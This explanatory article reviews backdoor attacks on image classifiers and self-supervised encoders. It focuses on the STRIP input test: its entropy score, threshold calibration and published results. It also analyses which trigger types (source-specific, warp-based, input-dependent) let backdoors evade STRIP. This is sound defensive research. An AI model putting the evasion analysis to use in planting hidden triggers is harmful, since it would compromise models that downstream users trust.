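# STRIP and SSL-Cleanse: detecting neural network backdoors by perturbing inputs and by recovering triggers

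## What a backdoor is and what a defender can observe

A backdoor in a neural network is a hidden behaviour that someone has planted and that appears only when the input carries a particular pattern or change, called the trigger. On any other input, the network works as its users expect. Some researchers call a backdoor a trojan. The US standards agency NIST (2025) dates the first backdoor attack on image classifiers to 2017, and concern has grown as more people use networks that somebody else trained. Companies outsource training or download finished models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports that these companies often have little or no view of the data behind the models. It is the final report of TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on detecting backdoors.

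A defender can look for signs of a backdoor in the inputs or in the network. While the model is running, *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) tests each input by blending it with other images and measuring how uncertain the model's predictions become. Before a network goes into use, a defender can instead search it for a small image change that would act as a trigger. *SSL-Cleanse* (Zheng, Xue and colleagues, 2023) does this for networks trained without labels.

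### A backdoored digit classifier

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and assigns the picture to one of a fixed list of classes. Its last step, the softmax, turns raw scores into class probabilities that add up to 1. The predicted label is the class with the highest probability. For a handwritten 8, a good digit classifier might give 0.97 to 8, 0.02 to 3 and split the remaining 0.01 among the other digits.

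Gao and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a small backdoored classifier trained on MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. The trigger was a square of nine pixels in the bottom right corner, 1.15% of the image. The target class, which the attacker wants the model to assign to triggered inputs, was 7. They poisoned 600 training images, altering them so that training would tie the square to the label 7. (Gao and colleagues give the size of the whole training set as 50,000 images but the clean remainder as 44,000, so the poisoned share is between 1.2% and 1.4%.) The trained network correctly classified 98.86% of clean inputs (those without the trigger) and labelled 99.86% of triggered inputs as 7.

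That last figure is the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the target class. It needs a baseline, because a network with no backdoor also puts some images in that class. *BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021) reports that on a set of house-number photographs, a network with no backdoor assigned 37.53% of triggered images to the target class, because that class was the most common one.

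Clean accuracy doesn't help a defender detect a backdoor. The same digit classifier scored 98.62% when trained without poison, marginally worse than the backdoored one. Gao and colleagues found that a backdoor lowered accuracy from 88.27% to 87.23% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and by 0.16 percentage points on the traffic-sign set GTSRB. In any case, a buyer has no unpoisoned version of the model to compare with. According to NIST, poisoning that aims to make a model useless is usually easy to notice because standard performance metrics fall sharply. A backdoor barely changes those metrics because ordinary test images never contain the trigger.

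A defender who knew the trigger could expose the backdoor by adding it to test images. But a trigger can have any shape, colour, size or position, and an attacker is very unlikely to supply the poisoned samples with the model.

### How triggers differ

Triggers vary in how much of the image they occupy. A patch trigger covers a small region, like the nine-pixel square or a sticker on a road sign. A global trigger changes the whole image faintly, for instance by strengthening certain spatial frequencies, so that no single region looks odd. *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning* (Li, Pang and colleagues) uses a global trigger. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) adds semantic triggers, which are natural attributes such as a pair of glasses in one region of the image, and geometric warps, which can shift pixels everywhere.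 Trigger size matters for methods that try to recover the trigger, because a search for a suspiciously small region has little to find when the change covers every pixel.

Triggers also vary in how much their effect depends on the image they are added to. An input-agnostic trigger is one fixed pattern that works on almost any input. Gao and colleagues designed STRIP to catch this kind of trigger, which is very convenient for an attacker in the physical world because a backdoored face-recognition system will identify anyone wearing the right glasses as the person with access.

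A source-specific trigger works only on inputs from classes that the attacker selected. In one of Gao and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, the attack covered seven source classes and the target was "horse". With the trigger added, the model classified 98.20% of images from the source classes as horses, but only 19.7% of ships and 12.4% of trucks, which were not source classes. Other triggers change with each input, so a pattern that works on one image may not work on another. NIST calls both these and global triggers "functional", but varying with the input and being global are separate properties, and a defence may handle one and fail on the other.

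The literature also classifies attacks by how they map source classes to target classes, and *DeBackdoor* (2025) uses the usual names. In an all-to-one attack, the model assigns triggered inputs from every class to a single target class. In an all-to-all attack, each source class has its own target, and a one-to-one attack sends a single source class to a single target.

### Encoders trained without labels

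Ordinary classifier training requires a label for every image, and labels are expensive. Self-supervised learning avoids most of that cost by splitting training into two stages. Developers first train an encoder, a network that turns an image into a vector of numbers (its representation), on a large set of unlabelled images. Often, someone else then builds a small downstream classifier on top of the encoder for a particular task, using few labels.

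Contrastive training is a common way to train an encoder without labels. SimCLR, a popular version that Jia and colleagues describe, takes a batch of N images and makes two random variants of each by cropping, blurring and similar operations, which gives 2N pictures. Two variants of the same image form a positive pair, and any two pictures from different images form a negative pair. Training adjusts the encoder until the vectors of a positive pair point in nearly the same direction and those of a negative pair do not. The formula resembles a softmax. For a given picture, each of the other 2N − 1 pictures gets a score that grows exponentially with its similarity to that picture, and training increases the share of the total that belongs to the other variant of the same image. Some later methods, such as BYOL, pull the two variants together without explicitly pushing other images away.

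The encoder is trained without labels, but it tends to give pictures of dogs similar vectors, and a simple classifier can then separate them from pictures of lorries. Jia and colleagues used a classifier with just two hidden layers. Because the classifier's only input is the encoder's vectors, it can inherit a backdoor from the encoder. If the encoder gives every triggered image a vector close to those of the target class, the classifier will assign triggered images to that class, even though its own training data were clean and correctly labelled.

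Jia and colleagues measured this with an encoder trained on CIFAR-10 and a downstream classifier for 43 kinds of traffic sign. The classifier labeled 2.79% of triggered images as the target class, a priority sign, when the encoder was clean, and 98.64% when it was backdoored. Accuracy on signs without the trigger was 81.84% with the clean encoder and 82.27% with the backdoored one, so it would not have alerted the people who built the classifier to the backdoor.

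### What the attacker controls

*Mutual Information Guided Backdoor Mitigation for Pre-trained Encoders* (2024) distinguishes attackers who interfere with an encoder's training from those who poison data on the internet and wait for someone to train on it. Jia and colleagues consider an attacker who controls training, either an untrustworthy provider or a third party who modifies a clean encoder and republishes it. This attacker can choose the encoder's training objective.

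An attacker who only poisons data has much less control than one who runs the training. In *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, Saha, Tejankar and colleagues (2021) assumed an attacker who releases altered pictures on the web, hopes that a developer's script collects them, and knows nothing about the network that will train on them. They poisoned about 650 images, 0.5% of a 100-class subset of the ImageNet photo collection. For encoders trained with BYOL, averaged over ten pairs of trigger and target class, clean accuracy was 60.0% without the poison and 61.6% with it. Of the 5,000 validation images, the number that the downstream classifier wrongly put in the target class when the trigger was present rose from 15 to 1,442, a success rate of roughly 29%. This is far below the rate achieved by controlling training in the traffic-sign experiment, though the two experiments used different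 datasets.

The result depended heavily on the encoder's training method. With Jigsaw and RotNet, two older methods that do not pull variants of an image together, the counts rose only from 47 to 58 and from 49 to 63. Saha and colleagues suspect that pulling variants together makes an encoder vulnerable. They may be right, but the older methods also reached only about 20% clean accuracy in this test, and an encoder that represents everything poorly might be hard to backdoor for that reason alone. Li and colleagues later obtained much higher success rates while poisoning at most 1% of the data. Zheng and colleagues built SSL-Cleanse to defend against data-only attacks.

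Besides data poisoning, Reese and colleagues list direct changes to a network's weights and malicious components in its architecture as ways to plant a backdoor. With any of these methods, the attacker must later feed the model an input containing the trigger, which gives the defender a second chance to notice the attack.

### Two questions, two kinds of access

The defender can therefore check whether an input carries a trigger or whether the model contains a backdoor. Li and colleagues call these defences input inspection and model inspection. They list another kind, filtering poisoned examples out of the training data, but the buyer of a finished model rarely has that data.

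To test inputs with STRIP, a defender needs only the model's output probabilities and a small set of clean images, which don't have to be labeled. But STRIP adds computation to every prediction, and it can detect a backdoor only once someone submits an input containing the trigger.

Model inspection happens once, before deployment, when no triggered input is available. One approach is trigger recovery, in which an optimiser searches for a small image change that makes the model give many different inputs much the same output. Reese and colleagues judge it arguably the most successful approach in the TrojAI programme. The best-known version for ordinary classifiers is Neural Cleanse (Wang and colleagues, 2019), which repeats the search for every class. Gao and colleagues call it a black-box method because it does not read individual neurons, but its search follows gradients, and computing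 those exactly requires access to the weights. Encoders are harder to inspect because there may be no list of classes to search and no known downstream task.

| | STRIP | Neural Cleanse | SSL-Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it examines | Each input | A classifier | An encoder |
| When | During use | Before use | Before use |
| Access to the model | Output probabilities | Weights, for gradients | Weights, for gradients |
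| Clean images | A small held-out set | A small set | A small set, not necessarily from the training data |
| Labels | None | The list of classes | None |

Some defenders have less to work with. *DeBackdoor* considers a defender who receives the model as an executable file, along with a few clean samples, and can observe only its outputs. The defender must decide whether to trust the model before deploying it.

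The question about the model is also harder to state precisely. A network that keeps confusing two classes may have a backdoor or may just be badly trained. Even a network without a backdoor can fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered after training to cause errors, and some of these alterations work across many images. Networks also learn shortcuts without any poisoning, such as associating cows with grass, and an attacker can sometimes exploit these like a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues report that false alarms were a major problem throughout the programme, and that many were ordinary misclassifications. Finding a small change that redirects a network's predictions is evidence of a backdoor, but such changes can also exist for an unpoisoned network.

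### Counting the errors

A test of inputs can make two kinds of error. The false rejection rate is the share of clean inputs that it wrongly flags, and the false acceptance rate is the share of triggered inputs that it lets through. The defender chooses a threshold that sets both rates, and lowering one rate generally raises the other. For the nine-pixel square trigger on MNIST, Gao and colleagues measured a false acceptance rate of 1.85% at a false rejection rate of 1%, and 0.75% at a false rejection rate of 3%.

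Suppose 100,000 digits arrive and 1,000 carry the square trigger. At the 1% setting, the test flags 990 of the 99,000 clean digits and misses 18 or 19 of the triggered ones, so about half of its alarms are false. At the 3% setting, it misses only seven or eight but raises 2,970 false alarms. If only ten of the 100,000 inputs carried the trigger, the 1% setting would still produce about 1,000 false alarms. Both error rates can therefore be low while nearly every flagged input is clean. The share of alarms that are false depends on how often attacks occur, which the defender does not know.

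A test of models can make the same two mistakes, flagging a clean network or passing a backdoored one. Each network counts as a single trial, so estimating the error rates takes many networks. Zheng and colleagues used 1,200 encoders in their evaluation, and the TrojAI teams trained 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors.

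## How STRIP tests an input while the model is running

STRIP is short for "strong intentional perturbation". An input-agnostic trigger works on almost any image, so it should still work after you blend the image containing it with another picture. Blending a clean image with another picture will usually change the model's prediction or make it less certain. Gao and colleagues used this difference to build a test that runs alongside the model and doesn't need an example of the trigger.

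### The procedure

For each incoming image x, STRIP goes through four steps.

1. It makes N copies of x, called replicas, and superimposes a different image on each, drawn at random from a held-out set of clean images. The main experiments used N = 100.
2. It runs the model on x itself, to get the ordinary prediction, and on all N replicas.
3. It computes how uncertain the model is about each replica, as an entropy, and averages the N values.
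4. It compares the average with a threshold fixed in advance and flags x if the average is at or below it.

Gao and colleagues illustrate this with the backdoored digit classifier described earlier, whose trigger is a nine-pixel square and whose target class is 7. They blended a clean 8 with a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7, and the predicted digit varied from blend to blend. When they added the square to the same 8 and repeated the four blends, the classifier returned 7 every time. They also blended 1,000 random digits into each test image, and the classifier again predicted a mixture of digits for the clean images but only 7s for the triggered ones.

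The pictures used for blending only have to disturb the input, so they can come from a different dataset. Gao, Kim and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method*, a follow-up that extends STRIP to text and audio. They blended pictures of traffic signs into the inputs of a CIFAR-10 classifier and could still separate triggered images from clean ones.

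STRIP either flags an input or doesn't, and the operator decides what to do with a flagged input. One option is to withhold the prediction. The documentation for *art.estimators.poison_mitigation*, a module in the open-source security library Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, lists an abstain function for STRIP that returns a row of zeros.

### Why the trigger should survive blending

The poisoned training images varied in content and shared only the trigger. A model that classifies nearly every triggered image as the target class must have learned to give the trigger more weight than the rest of the image. Blending changes the rest of the image but leaves the trigger in place, so the prediction should stay the same. Gao and colleagues conclude that a stronger attack is easier to detect, because the more reliably a trigger produces the attacker's target class, the less the predictions vary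 under blending.

*Detecting Backdoor in Deep Neural Networks via Intentional Adversarial Perturbations* (2021), which proposes a rival test, objects that blending changes every pixel, including those of the trigger. It describes a triggered image that STRIP missed because the image's entropy after blending was about the same as that of clean images. The argument from dominance therefore holds only if the trigger is strong enough to work at reduced contrast with another picture on top.

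STRIP can often separate inputs with simple fixed triggers from clean ones. *STEP* (2026), a paper on backdoors in audio models, tested STRIP on a speaker-recognition network with two triggers that work when added to any speaker's recording. It reports AUROC values of 99.97% and 100%. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen triggered input is scored as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect separation.

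### The entropy formula

The model's output for one replica is a list of M probabilities, y₁ to y_M, one for each class. The entropy of the nth replica is

Hₙ = −(y₁ log₂ y₁ + y₂ log₂ y₂ + … + y_M log₂ y_M)

and a class with probability 0 contributes nothing. STRIP adds up the entropies of the replicas and divides by their number:

H_sum = H₁ + H₂ + … + H_N

H = H_sum / N

H is the input's score, measured in bits. A prediction that puts all its probability on one class has an entropy of 0 bits, and an even split between two classes has 1 bit. With ten classes, the maximum is log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, which occurs when the model gives every class a probability of 0.1. With the 43 classes of the traffic-sign dataset GTSRB, the maximum is 5.43 bits.

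Most real predictions have an entropy near the bottom of the range. A good classifier recognised the handwritten 8 in the previous section with a probability of 0.97, for example, and the entropy of that prediction is about 0.25 bits.

### What the score measures

The formula for the score calculates the entropy of each replica's prediction separately and then averages the results. A high score therefore means that the model was unsure about individual replicas, whether or not it gave them different labels. Gao and colleagues instead describe the score as the randomness of the predicted classes across the replicas. Their digit example fits that description, since the model gives many different answers for the replicas of a clean input but the same answer for all replicas of a triggered input.

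STRIP's score can be low even when the predicted classes vary widely across replicas. Suppose that STRIP makes ten replicas of a clean image, and a ten-class model assigns probability 1 to a different class for each one. The entropy Hₙ of every prediction is 0, so the score is 0 bits, and STRIP flags the clean image at any threshold of zero or above.

Now suppose that an image carries a trigger and the model gives the target class a probability of 0.6 in every replica, with the other 0.4 spread evenly over the remaining nine classes. Each of those nine gets 0.044. The entropy of each replica is then

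−0.6 log₂ 0.6 − 0.4 log₂ 0.044 ≈ 0.44 + 1.80 = 2.24 bits

and so is the average. The label is the target class every time, exactly the constancy that STRIP is supposed to catch, but 2.24 bits is far above any threshold in the original experiments. The triggered image passes.

Research on uncertainty in neural networks has a standard way to separate the two quantities. If you average the N lists of probabilities first and take the entropy of the result, you get a total, and *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (2020) gives the identity that splits it:

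entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the predictions + mutual information

The mutual information is the part due to disagreement between predictions. In that literature, the predictions usually come from running several models, or one randomized model several times, on the same input. In STRIP, they come from running one model on several altered inputs, but the arithmetic is the same. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Epistemic Predictions* (2025) applies the same average as STRIP to groups of networks and measures disagreement with a separate term.

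| Predictions on the replicas (ten classes) | STRIP's score, bits | Entropy of the average prediction, bits | Disagreement, bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain, same class each time | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Certain, ten different classes | 0 | 3.32 | 3.32 |
| Same class at 0.6 each time | 2.24 | 2.24 | 0 |
| Ten different classes, each at 0.6 once | 2.24 | 3.32 | 1.08 |

STRIP works in practice because a classifier's confidence and its consistency across blends tend to rise and fall together. Blending a clean photograph with another one usually lowers both, while a strong trigger keeps both high. This pattern does not hold for the models in the examples. An overconfident classifier that gives firm answers even to nonsense blends will push the entropy of clean inputs towards 0 bits, and a classifier that is never very confident will keep the entropy of triggered inputs high.

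STRIP needs probabilities to apply this formula. If a service returns only a label, the natural substitute is to give that label a probability of 1, but then every input scores 0. A defender could instead count how often the replicas' labels differ, but that would be a different test from the one Gao and colleagues evaluated.

### Setting the threshold from clean inputs

Gao and colleagues set the threshold from clean inputs alone, because the defender has no triggered inputs and so can't look for the score that best separates the two groups. The defender runs a batch of clean images through the procedure, takes the mean and standard deviation of their scores, and assumes the scores follow a normal distribution. The defender then chooses a false rejection rate, say 1%, and sets the threshold at the score below which 1% of that distribution lies.

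In a normal distribution, 1% of values lie more than 2.33 standard deviations below the mean. For one of the backdoored CIFAR-10 models, the clean scores had a mean of 0.97 bits and a standard deviation of 0.30, which gives

0.97 − 2.33 × 0.30 ≈ 0.27 bits

Gao and colleagues give 0.28, and rounding in the published mean and standard deviation is enough to explain the difference. They set the threshold at 0.20 for a false rejection rate of 0.5%.

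This procedure controls only the false rejection rate. The false acceptance rate depends on the entropy of triggered inputs, which the defender can learn only by guessing the attacker's trigger, or once it is too late to stop the attack.

Gao and colleagues justify the assumption that clean images' scores are normally distributed by the shape of their histograms. Their CIFAR-10 results support this assumption. The lowest score among 2,000 clean images was 0.029 bits, and a normal distribution with the mean and standard deviation above would put one or two images out of 2,000 below that point.

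The normal distribution fits MNIST less well. The mean entropy of clean digits was 0.196 bits and the standard deviation was 0.074, so zero is only 2.65 standard deviations below the mean. The fitted curve therefore puts about 0.4% of clean digits below zero, although entropy can't be negative. If a defender chooses a false rejection rate lower than that, the threshold is negative and the test never flags anything. Gao and colleagues had this problem at a rate of 0.05% and omitted that setting.

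The false rejection rate depends on how scores vary between clean images. Some images are much easier to disturb than others, and the resulting spread of scores need not be normal. Averaging 100 replicas doesn't change this. Averages of many independent values tend towards a normal distribution, but here that applies to repeated tests of the same image. If more clean images have very low scores than a normal distribution would have, the real false rejection rate will be higher than the one the defender chose.

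A simple alternative is to rank the clean scores and read the threshold from the ranking. In their follow-up, Gao and colleagues dropped the normal fit and used the 20th-lowest of 2,000 clean scores as the 1% threshold. *IDEA* (2026) took a similar approach when adapting STRIP to agents that operate a computer's graphical interface. It used 1,000 clean steps to set a threshold aimed at 1% false alarms. It then measured a rate of 1.1% on 1,000 fresh clean steps for an agent backdoored with a patch trigger. Ranking needs a fair number of clean images. With only 100, the 1% threshold depends on the single lowest score, and a fitted curve may give a more stable threshold even if the fit is slightly wrong.

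However the defender sets the threshold, it is specific to one model. Gao and colleagues trained a second backdoored CIFAR-10 classifier with the same architecture and a different trigger. Its clean scores had a mean of 1.11 bits, and its 1% threshold was 0.38 bits. That threshold would reject roughly 2.5% of clean images if applied to the first classifier. The defender therefore must recalibrate after every update to the model.

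Software packages implement STRIP differently, so two papers that report STRIP results may have run noticeably different tests. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox defaults to 20 replicas and a rate of 1%, while TrojanZoo's *input_filtering* module defaults to 64 replicas and a false positive rate of 5%. BackdoorBench's *detection_infer.strip* uses the smallest and largest entropy among the clean samples as thresholds, whereas the original STRIP has only a lower threshold.

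### The original results

Gao and colleagues tested STRIP on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. The MNIST classifier had two convolutional and two dense layers, the CIFAR-10 classifier had eight convolutional layers, and the GTSRB classifier was a 20-layer residual network. Each test used 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered inputs, with 100 replicas per input. Besides the square, the triggers included a heart shape scaled to the full size of the digit image, a small coloured patch and a larger one.

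| Dataset and trigger | Mean clean score, bits | Standard deviation | Threshold at 1% false rejection | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, square | 0.196 | 0.074 | 0.026 | 1.85% |
| MNIST, heart | 0.189 | 0.071 | 0.0235 | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, small trigger | 0.97 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, large trigger | 1.11 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0% |
| GTSRB, small trigger | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.081 | 0% |

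On the colour datasets, triggered and clean images had widely separated scores. With the small trigger on CIFAR-10, the highest score of any triggered image was less than a hundred-millionth of a bit, while the lowest clean score was 0.029 bits. Zero misses in 2,000 is still compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 0.15%.

In the abstract, Gao and colleagues claim an overall false acceptance rate of less than 1% at a false rejection rate of 1%. This holds only as an average, because 37 of the 2,000 digits carrying the MNIST square trigger (1.85%) got through. When they compare STRIP with other defences, they give its false acceptance rate as 0.46%, the mean of the four MNIST and CIFAR-10 results in the table. An average over triggers isn't much use to a defender, who faces whichever trigger the attacker picked. In the body of the paper, they also write that a 1% false rejection rate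 always keeps false acceptance below 1%, which their own MNIST result contradicts.

The clean scores suggest why the square on MNIST was the hard case. The average clean digit scored 0.196 bits, only 6% of the ten-class maximum, against 29% for CIFAR-10 with the small trigger. The digit classifier therefore stayed fairly confident about most blends even though the predicted digit kept changing, a milder form of the case in which certain but contradictory predictions score 0. This forces the threshold down to 0.026 bits. To score below it, a triggered digit needs a target-class probability of about 0.998 in every replica, if the remaining probability is spread evenly. Suppose instead that the model is certain about most of the 100 replicas and the rest have an entropy of 2.24 bits each, as in the example with a probability of 0.6. Two of these uncertain replicas are enough to lift a triggered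 digit over the threshold on MNIST, while it would take 13 on CIFAR-10, where the threshold is 0.28.

When Gao and colleagues trained a larger, eight-layer classifier on MNIST with the same square, the false acceptance rate at 1% false rejection fell from 1.85% to 0%. On CIFAR-10, STRIP missed 0.6% of images carrying the large trigger when the network had two convolutional layers and one dense layer, and none when it had eight layers. Gao and colleagues suggest that a deeper model memorises the trigger more firmly and that its predictions on clean inputs are easier to disturb. Both effects would widen the gap between clean and triggered inputs, but the researchers did not test the two explanations separately.

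The STRIP paper also reports on ten triggered images that its test had missed in the shallow CIFAR-10 network. The network assigned only four of them to the target class. The trigger had failed on the other six, so accepting them did not help the attacker. The false acceptance rate therefore overstates the danger somewhat, but ten images from one weak model are too few to say by how much.

Other researchers have reported weaker results for STRIP with similar triggers. *RPP* (2026) reran it on CIFAR-10 with the patch trigger from an early attack called BadNets, and STRIP caught 98.5% of triggered images while flagging 10.3% of clean ones. *Detecting Backdoor in Deep Neural Networks via Intentional Adversarial Perturbations* reports that STRIP detected 96.32% of triggered images on CIFAR-10, 73.95% on GTSRB and 63.40% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures. Both papers propose competing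 methods, so the researchers had little reason to tune STRIP carefully. But Gao and colleagues also got worse results on a model they hadn't trained, a backdoored traffic-sign classifier published by the Neural Cleanse researchers. Its trigger was a white square of two by two pixels, and at a false rejection rate of 3%, STRIP missed 7.30% of triggered images. Gao and colleagues attributed the weaker detection to the attack's success rate, which was 97.44%, compared with 100% in their own colour-image models. This explanation is plausible and fits the reasoning about dominance, but it also means that STRIP's perfect scores were obtained against attacks that almost always succeeded.

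### Transparent, large and multiple triggers

An attacker who hasn't heard of STRIP might still choose a trigger that happens to weaken it. Gao and colleagues tried several on CIFAR-10.

A faint trigger might not survive blending, so Gao and colleagues trained five classifiers with the small trigger at transparencies of 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, and set the false rejection rate at 0.5%. At 90% the trigger is almost invisible to a person, yet only 0.10% of triggered images (two in 2,000) went undetected. At the other four settings none did. The attack success rate was 99.93% at 90% transparency and 100% at the rest, which Gao and colleagues took as evidence that an attacker must give up some success to escape detection. The general idea is reasonable, but a difference of 0.07 percentage points is weak evidence for it. The scores are more informative. The highest score for a triggered image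 was a few millionths of a bit at 50% transparency and 0.62 bits at 90%, well above the threshold of 0.22. Making the trigger fainter therefore brought a few triggered images closer to the clean ones.

To test a large trigger, Gao and colleagues laid a Hello Kitty picture over the whole image at 70% transparency. The attack worked on 99.98% of triggered images. STRIP never tries to locate the trigger, so it doesn't depend on the trigger being small. The highest score for a triggered image was 0.0024 bits and the lowest for a clean image was 0.0035 bits, and they report both error rates as 0%.

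Where there is a gap between the clean and trojaned scores, STRIP gets 0% false rejection by placing the threshold at the lowest clean score in the batch. No clean image in that batch can score below the threshold, but the next clean image can. With 2,000 clean images, the chance of that is about 1 in 2,000, so the real false rejection rate is low but not zero. The error rates also make a gap of about a thousandth of a bit look wider than it is. A defender would be wiser to set the threshold higher and accept a few false alarms.

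An attacker can also plant more than one trigger. In one model, Gao and colleagues inserted ten, one targeting each class of CIFAR-10, and all ten worked on 100% of images. STRIP separated clean from triggered inputs completely for most of the classes. In the worst case, the trigger for "airplane", it missed 0.1% of triggered inputs at a false rejection rate of 0.5%. In another model, all ten triggers led to the same class, and STRIP missed no triggered inputs. These results are expected because STRIP tests one input at a time. As long as the trigger in that input dominates, the number of other triggers in the model makes no difference.

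All of these triggers are input-agnostic, as the method requires. Gao and colleagues also tested two attacks that target the method's assumptions. One uses a source-specific trigger, and the other is built to make the entropies of clean and triggered inputs similar.

### How many replicas, and what they cost

Using more replicas gives a steadier score but takes longer. Gao and colleagues varied the number of replicas, N, from 2 to 100 on GTSRB. When N was about 10 or more, every triggered image scored lower than every clean one.

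A defender can't run that experiment without triggered images, so STRIP proposes a rule that uses only clean ones. The defender computes the standard deviation of the clean images' scores for increasing N, and stops when it no longer changes much. On GTSRB, this rule also led to an N of about 10.

The rule makes sense once you separate the two things that make clean scores vary. Some images are easier to disturb than others, and that variation stays however many replicas you make. The rest comes from the luck of which pictures STRIP happened to draw for blending. If it draws them independently, the variance of the scores is

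variance between images + (variance between replicas of one image) / N

At N = 10, the variance due to chance is already a tenth of what it is with a single replica, so raising N to 100 can remove at most that remaining tenth. The defender should also calibrate with the same N that the test will use, because scores spread out more with fewer replicas, and a threshold set at N = 100 would then produce more false alarms than intended. The rule is limited because a steady standard deviation for clean inputs doesn't guarantee that the scores of triggered inputs have settled.

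Gao and colleagues timed the test on the GTSRB network, using a Tesla K80 graphics processor. An ordinary prediction took 4.63 ms. Making ten replicas took 0.1 ms and running the model on them took 6.025 ms, so STRIP added 6.125 ms. They describe this as 1.32 times longer than the original inference time, counting only the added time. If the test runs after the prediction, the two together take 10.755 ms, or 2.32 times as long as the prediction alone. Running the model on ten replicas takes much less time than ten separate predictions because the processor handles them as a batch.

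The timing is for N = 10, while the error rates in the table above are for N = 100. Gao and colleagues show that ten replicas are enough on GTSRB with one trigger, but they don't report the same check for MNIST, where the margin was smallest. At 0.6 ms per replica, 100 replicas would add about 60 ms, which could matter for a car reading road signs. *BeniFul* (2024) compares tests that rely on repeated predictions and counts 100 model runs per input for STRIP, 80 for TeCo and 10 for SCALE-UP. Because the replicas are independent, an operator with several copies of the model can run them in parallel, which reduces the delay but not the total computation.

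## Which backdoors STRIP misses, and why

In Gao and colleagues' main experiments, STRIP caught nearly every triggered image. The attacks in those experiments used a fixed trigger that worked on almost any picture and kept working after blending. STRIP can miss a backdoor whose trigger lacks either property. An attacker who knows about the test can also train the model to give clean and triggered inputs similar scores. Some clean inputs score low even without an attack.

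Two later papers, *TED++* (Le, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) and *IBD-PSC* (2024), tested STRIP against many attacks on 18-layer residual classifiers. Both papers propose rival detectors. The scores are AUROC values, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. A dash means the paper's main comparison left out that combination.

| Attack | Trigger | CIFAR-10, Le and colleagues | GTSRB, Le and colleagues | CIFAR-10, *IBD-PSC* | 200 ImageNet classes, *IBD-PSC* |
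|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Fixed patch | 0.641 | 0.953 | 0.931 | 0.840 |
| Blend | Faint fixed picture over the whole image | 0.739 | 0.915 | 0.453 | 0.799 |
| Ada-Patch | Patches, designed to evade tests of internal activations | 0.821 | 0.993 | – | – |
| Input-aware | Different pattern for each image | 0.987 | 0.998 | 0.962 | 0.528 |
| ISSBA | Invisible pattern, different for each image | – | – | 0.364 | 0.768 |
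| WaNet | Slight warp of the whole image | 0.456 | 0.456 | 0.469 | 0.563 |
| TaCT | Works only on selected classes | 0.460 | 0.425 | – | – |
| SSDT | Works only on selected classes and varies with the image | 0.492 | 0.511 | – | – |

### Triggers that work only on some images

A source-specific trigger produces the attacker's chosen output only when it appears on an image from a source class. Blending obscures the image, and once a replica no longer resembles a source class, the trigger tends to have no effect. The model's predictions then vary across replicas, as they would for a clean image.

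Gao and colleagues tested STRIP on the CIFAR-10 attack with seven source classes described earlier. They scored 2,000 clean images and 2,000 triggered images from the source classes and found that the two entropy distributions had different shapes but overlapped. They suggest that a defender who already had some triggered images could study the shapes and look for inputs with extremely low entropy. But STRIP is designed for defenders who have no such images, and Gao and colleagues concede that it is "not effective to detect source-label-specific triggers".

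Gao and colleagues also place these attacks outside their threat model, partly because an attacker interested in specific inputs might prefer adversarial examples, which don't require tampering with the model. This is a weak reason for ignoring source-specific triggers. They acknowledge that adversarial examples are hard to carry over into the physical world, where a sticker works well, and someone who wants cars to misread stop signs doesn't need a sticker that works on other signs too.

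Seven source classes out of ten is also a fairly easy case for STRIP. If the pictures used for blending come evenly from all ten classes, about 70% of them show a source class, so many replicas of a triggered image still resemble a class the trigger works on. With only one or a few source classes, the trigger should fail on more replicas. The TaCT results fit this explanation. STRIP did slightly worse than guessing, although the trigger worked on 99.75% of source-class images in CIFAR-10 and all of them in GTSRB.

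*Jigsaw Puzzle* (2022) found a similar difference in a malware classifier. STRIP's AUROC was 0.801 for a universal backdoor and below 0.486 for a selective one.

All-to-all attacks cause a related problem, because each source class has its own target. If a triggered cat becomes a dog and a triggered dog becomes a frog, blending a triggered cat with another animal can change the predicted class even if the trigger still works. *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations* (2023) reports that STRIP caught at most 52.72% of triggered images in any all-to-all attack, even with a threshold loose enough to flag 15% of clean images.

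### Triggers that blending destroys

Suppose STRIP blends two images by averaging them pixel by pixel. An opaque white square used as a trigger loses half its contrast but keeps its shape and position, and the model can usually still recognise it. A faint trigger pattern that changes each pixel by 8 brightness levels out of 256 changes it by only 4 after averaging, while the second image may change the same pixel by dozens. If the trigger stops working in most of the blended copies, the triggered image gets a score like a clean image's.

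A warp is even harder to preserve under blending because it adds no pattern of its own. *WaNet* (2021) introduced a trigger that slightly displaces the image's existing contents. Blending lays an unwarped picture over the displaced edges. The attack worked on 99.55% of CIFAR-10 images and 98.78% of traffic signs, but under STRIP the backdoored models had entropies in much the same range as clean models. The trigger does survive some other distortions. When the researchers displayed 50 triggered images on a screen and photographed them with a phone, the attack still worked on 96%.

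The two later comparisons are consistent with this result. Three of their four scores for WaNet are below 0.5, so triggered images tended to have slightly higher entropies than clean ones. Perhaps a half-destroyed trigger makes the model split its probability between the true class and the target class.

The evidence on triggers that change with each image is less consistent. *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (2020) describes models in which a trigger made for one image does not work on another. When the researchers added mismatched triggers to CIFAR-10 images, the model still gave the correct class 88.16% of the time. They argue that STRIP's blending also creates a mismatch because it changes the image's content. They report that STRIP's entropies covered a similar range to those of a clean model. Yet in the table, STRIP detects this attack better than it detects any other attack on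 CIFAR-10 and GTSRB.

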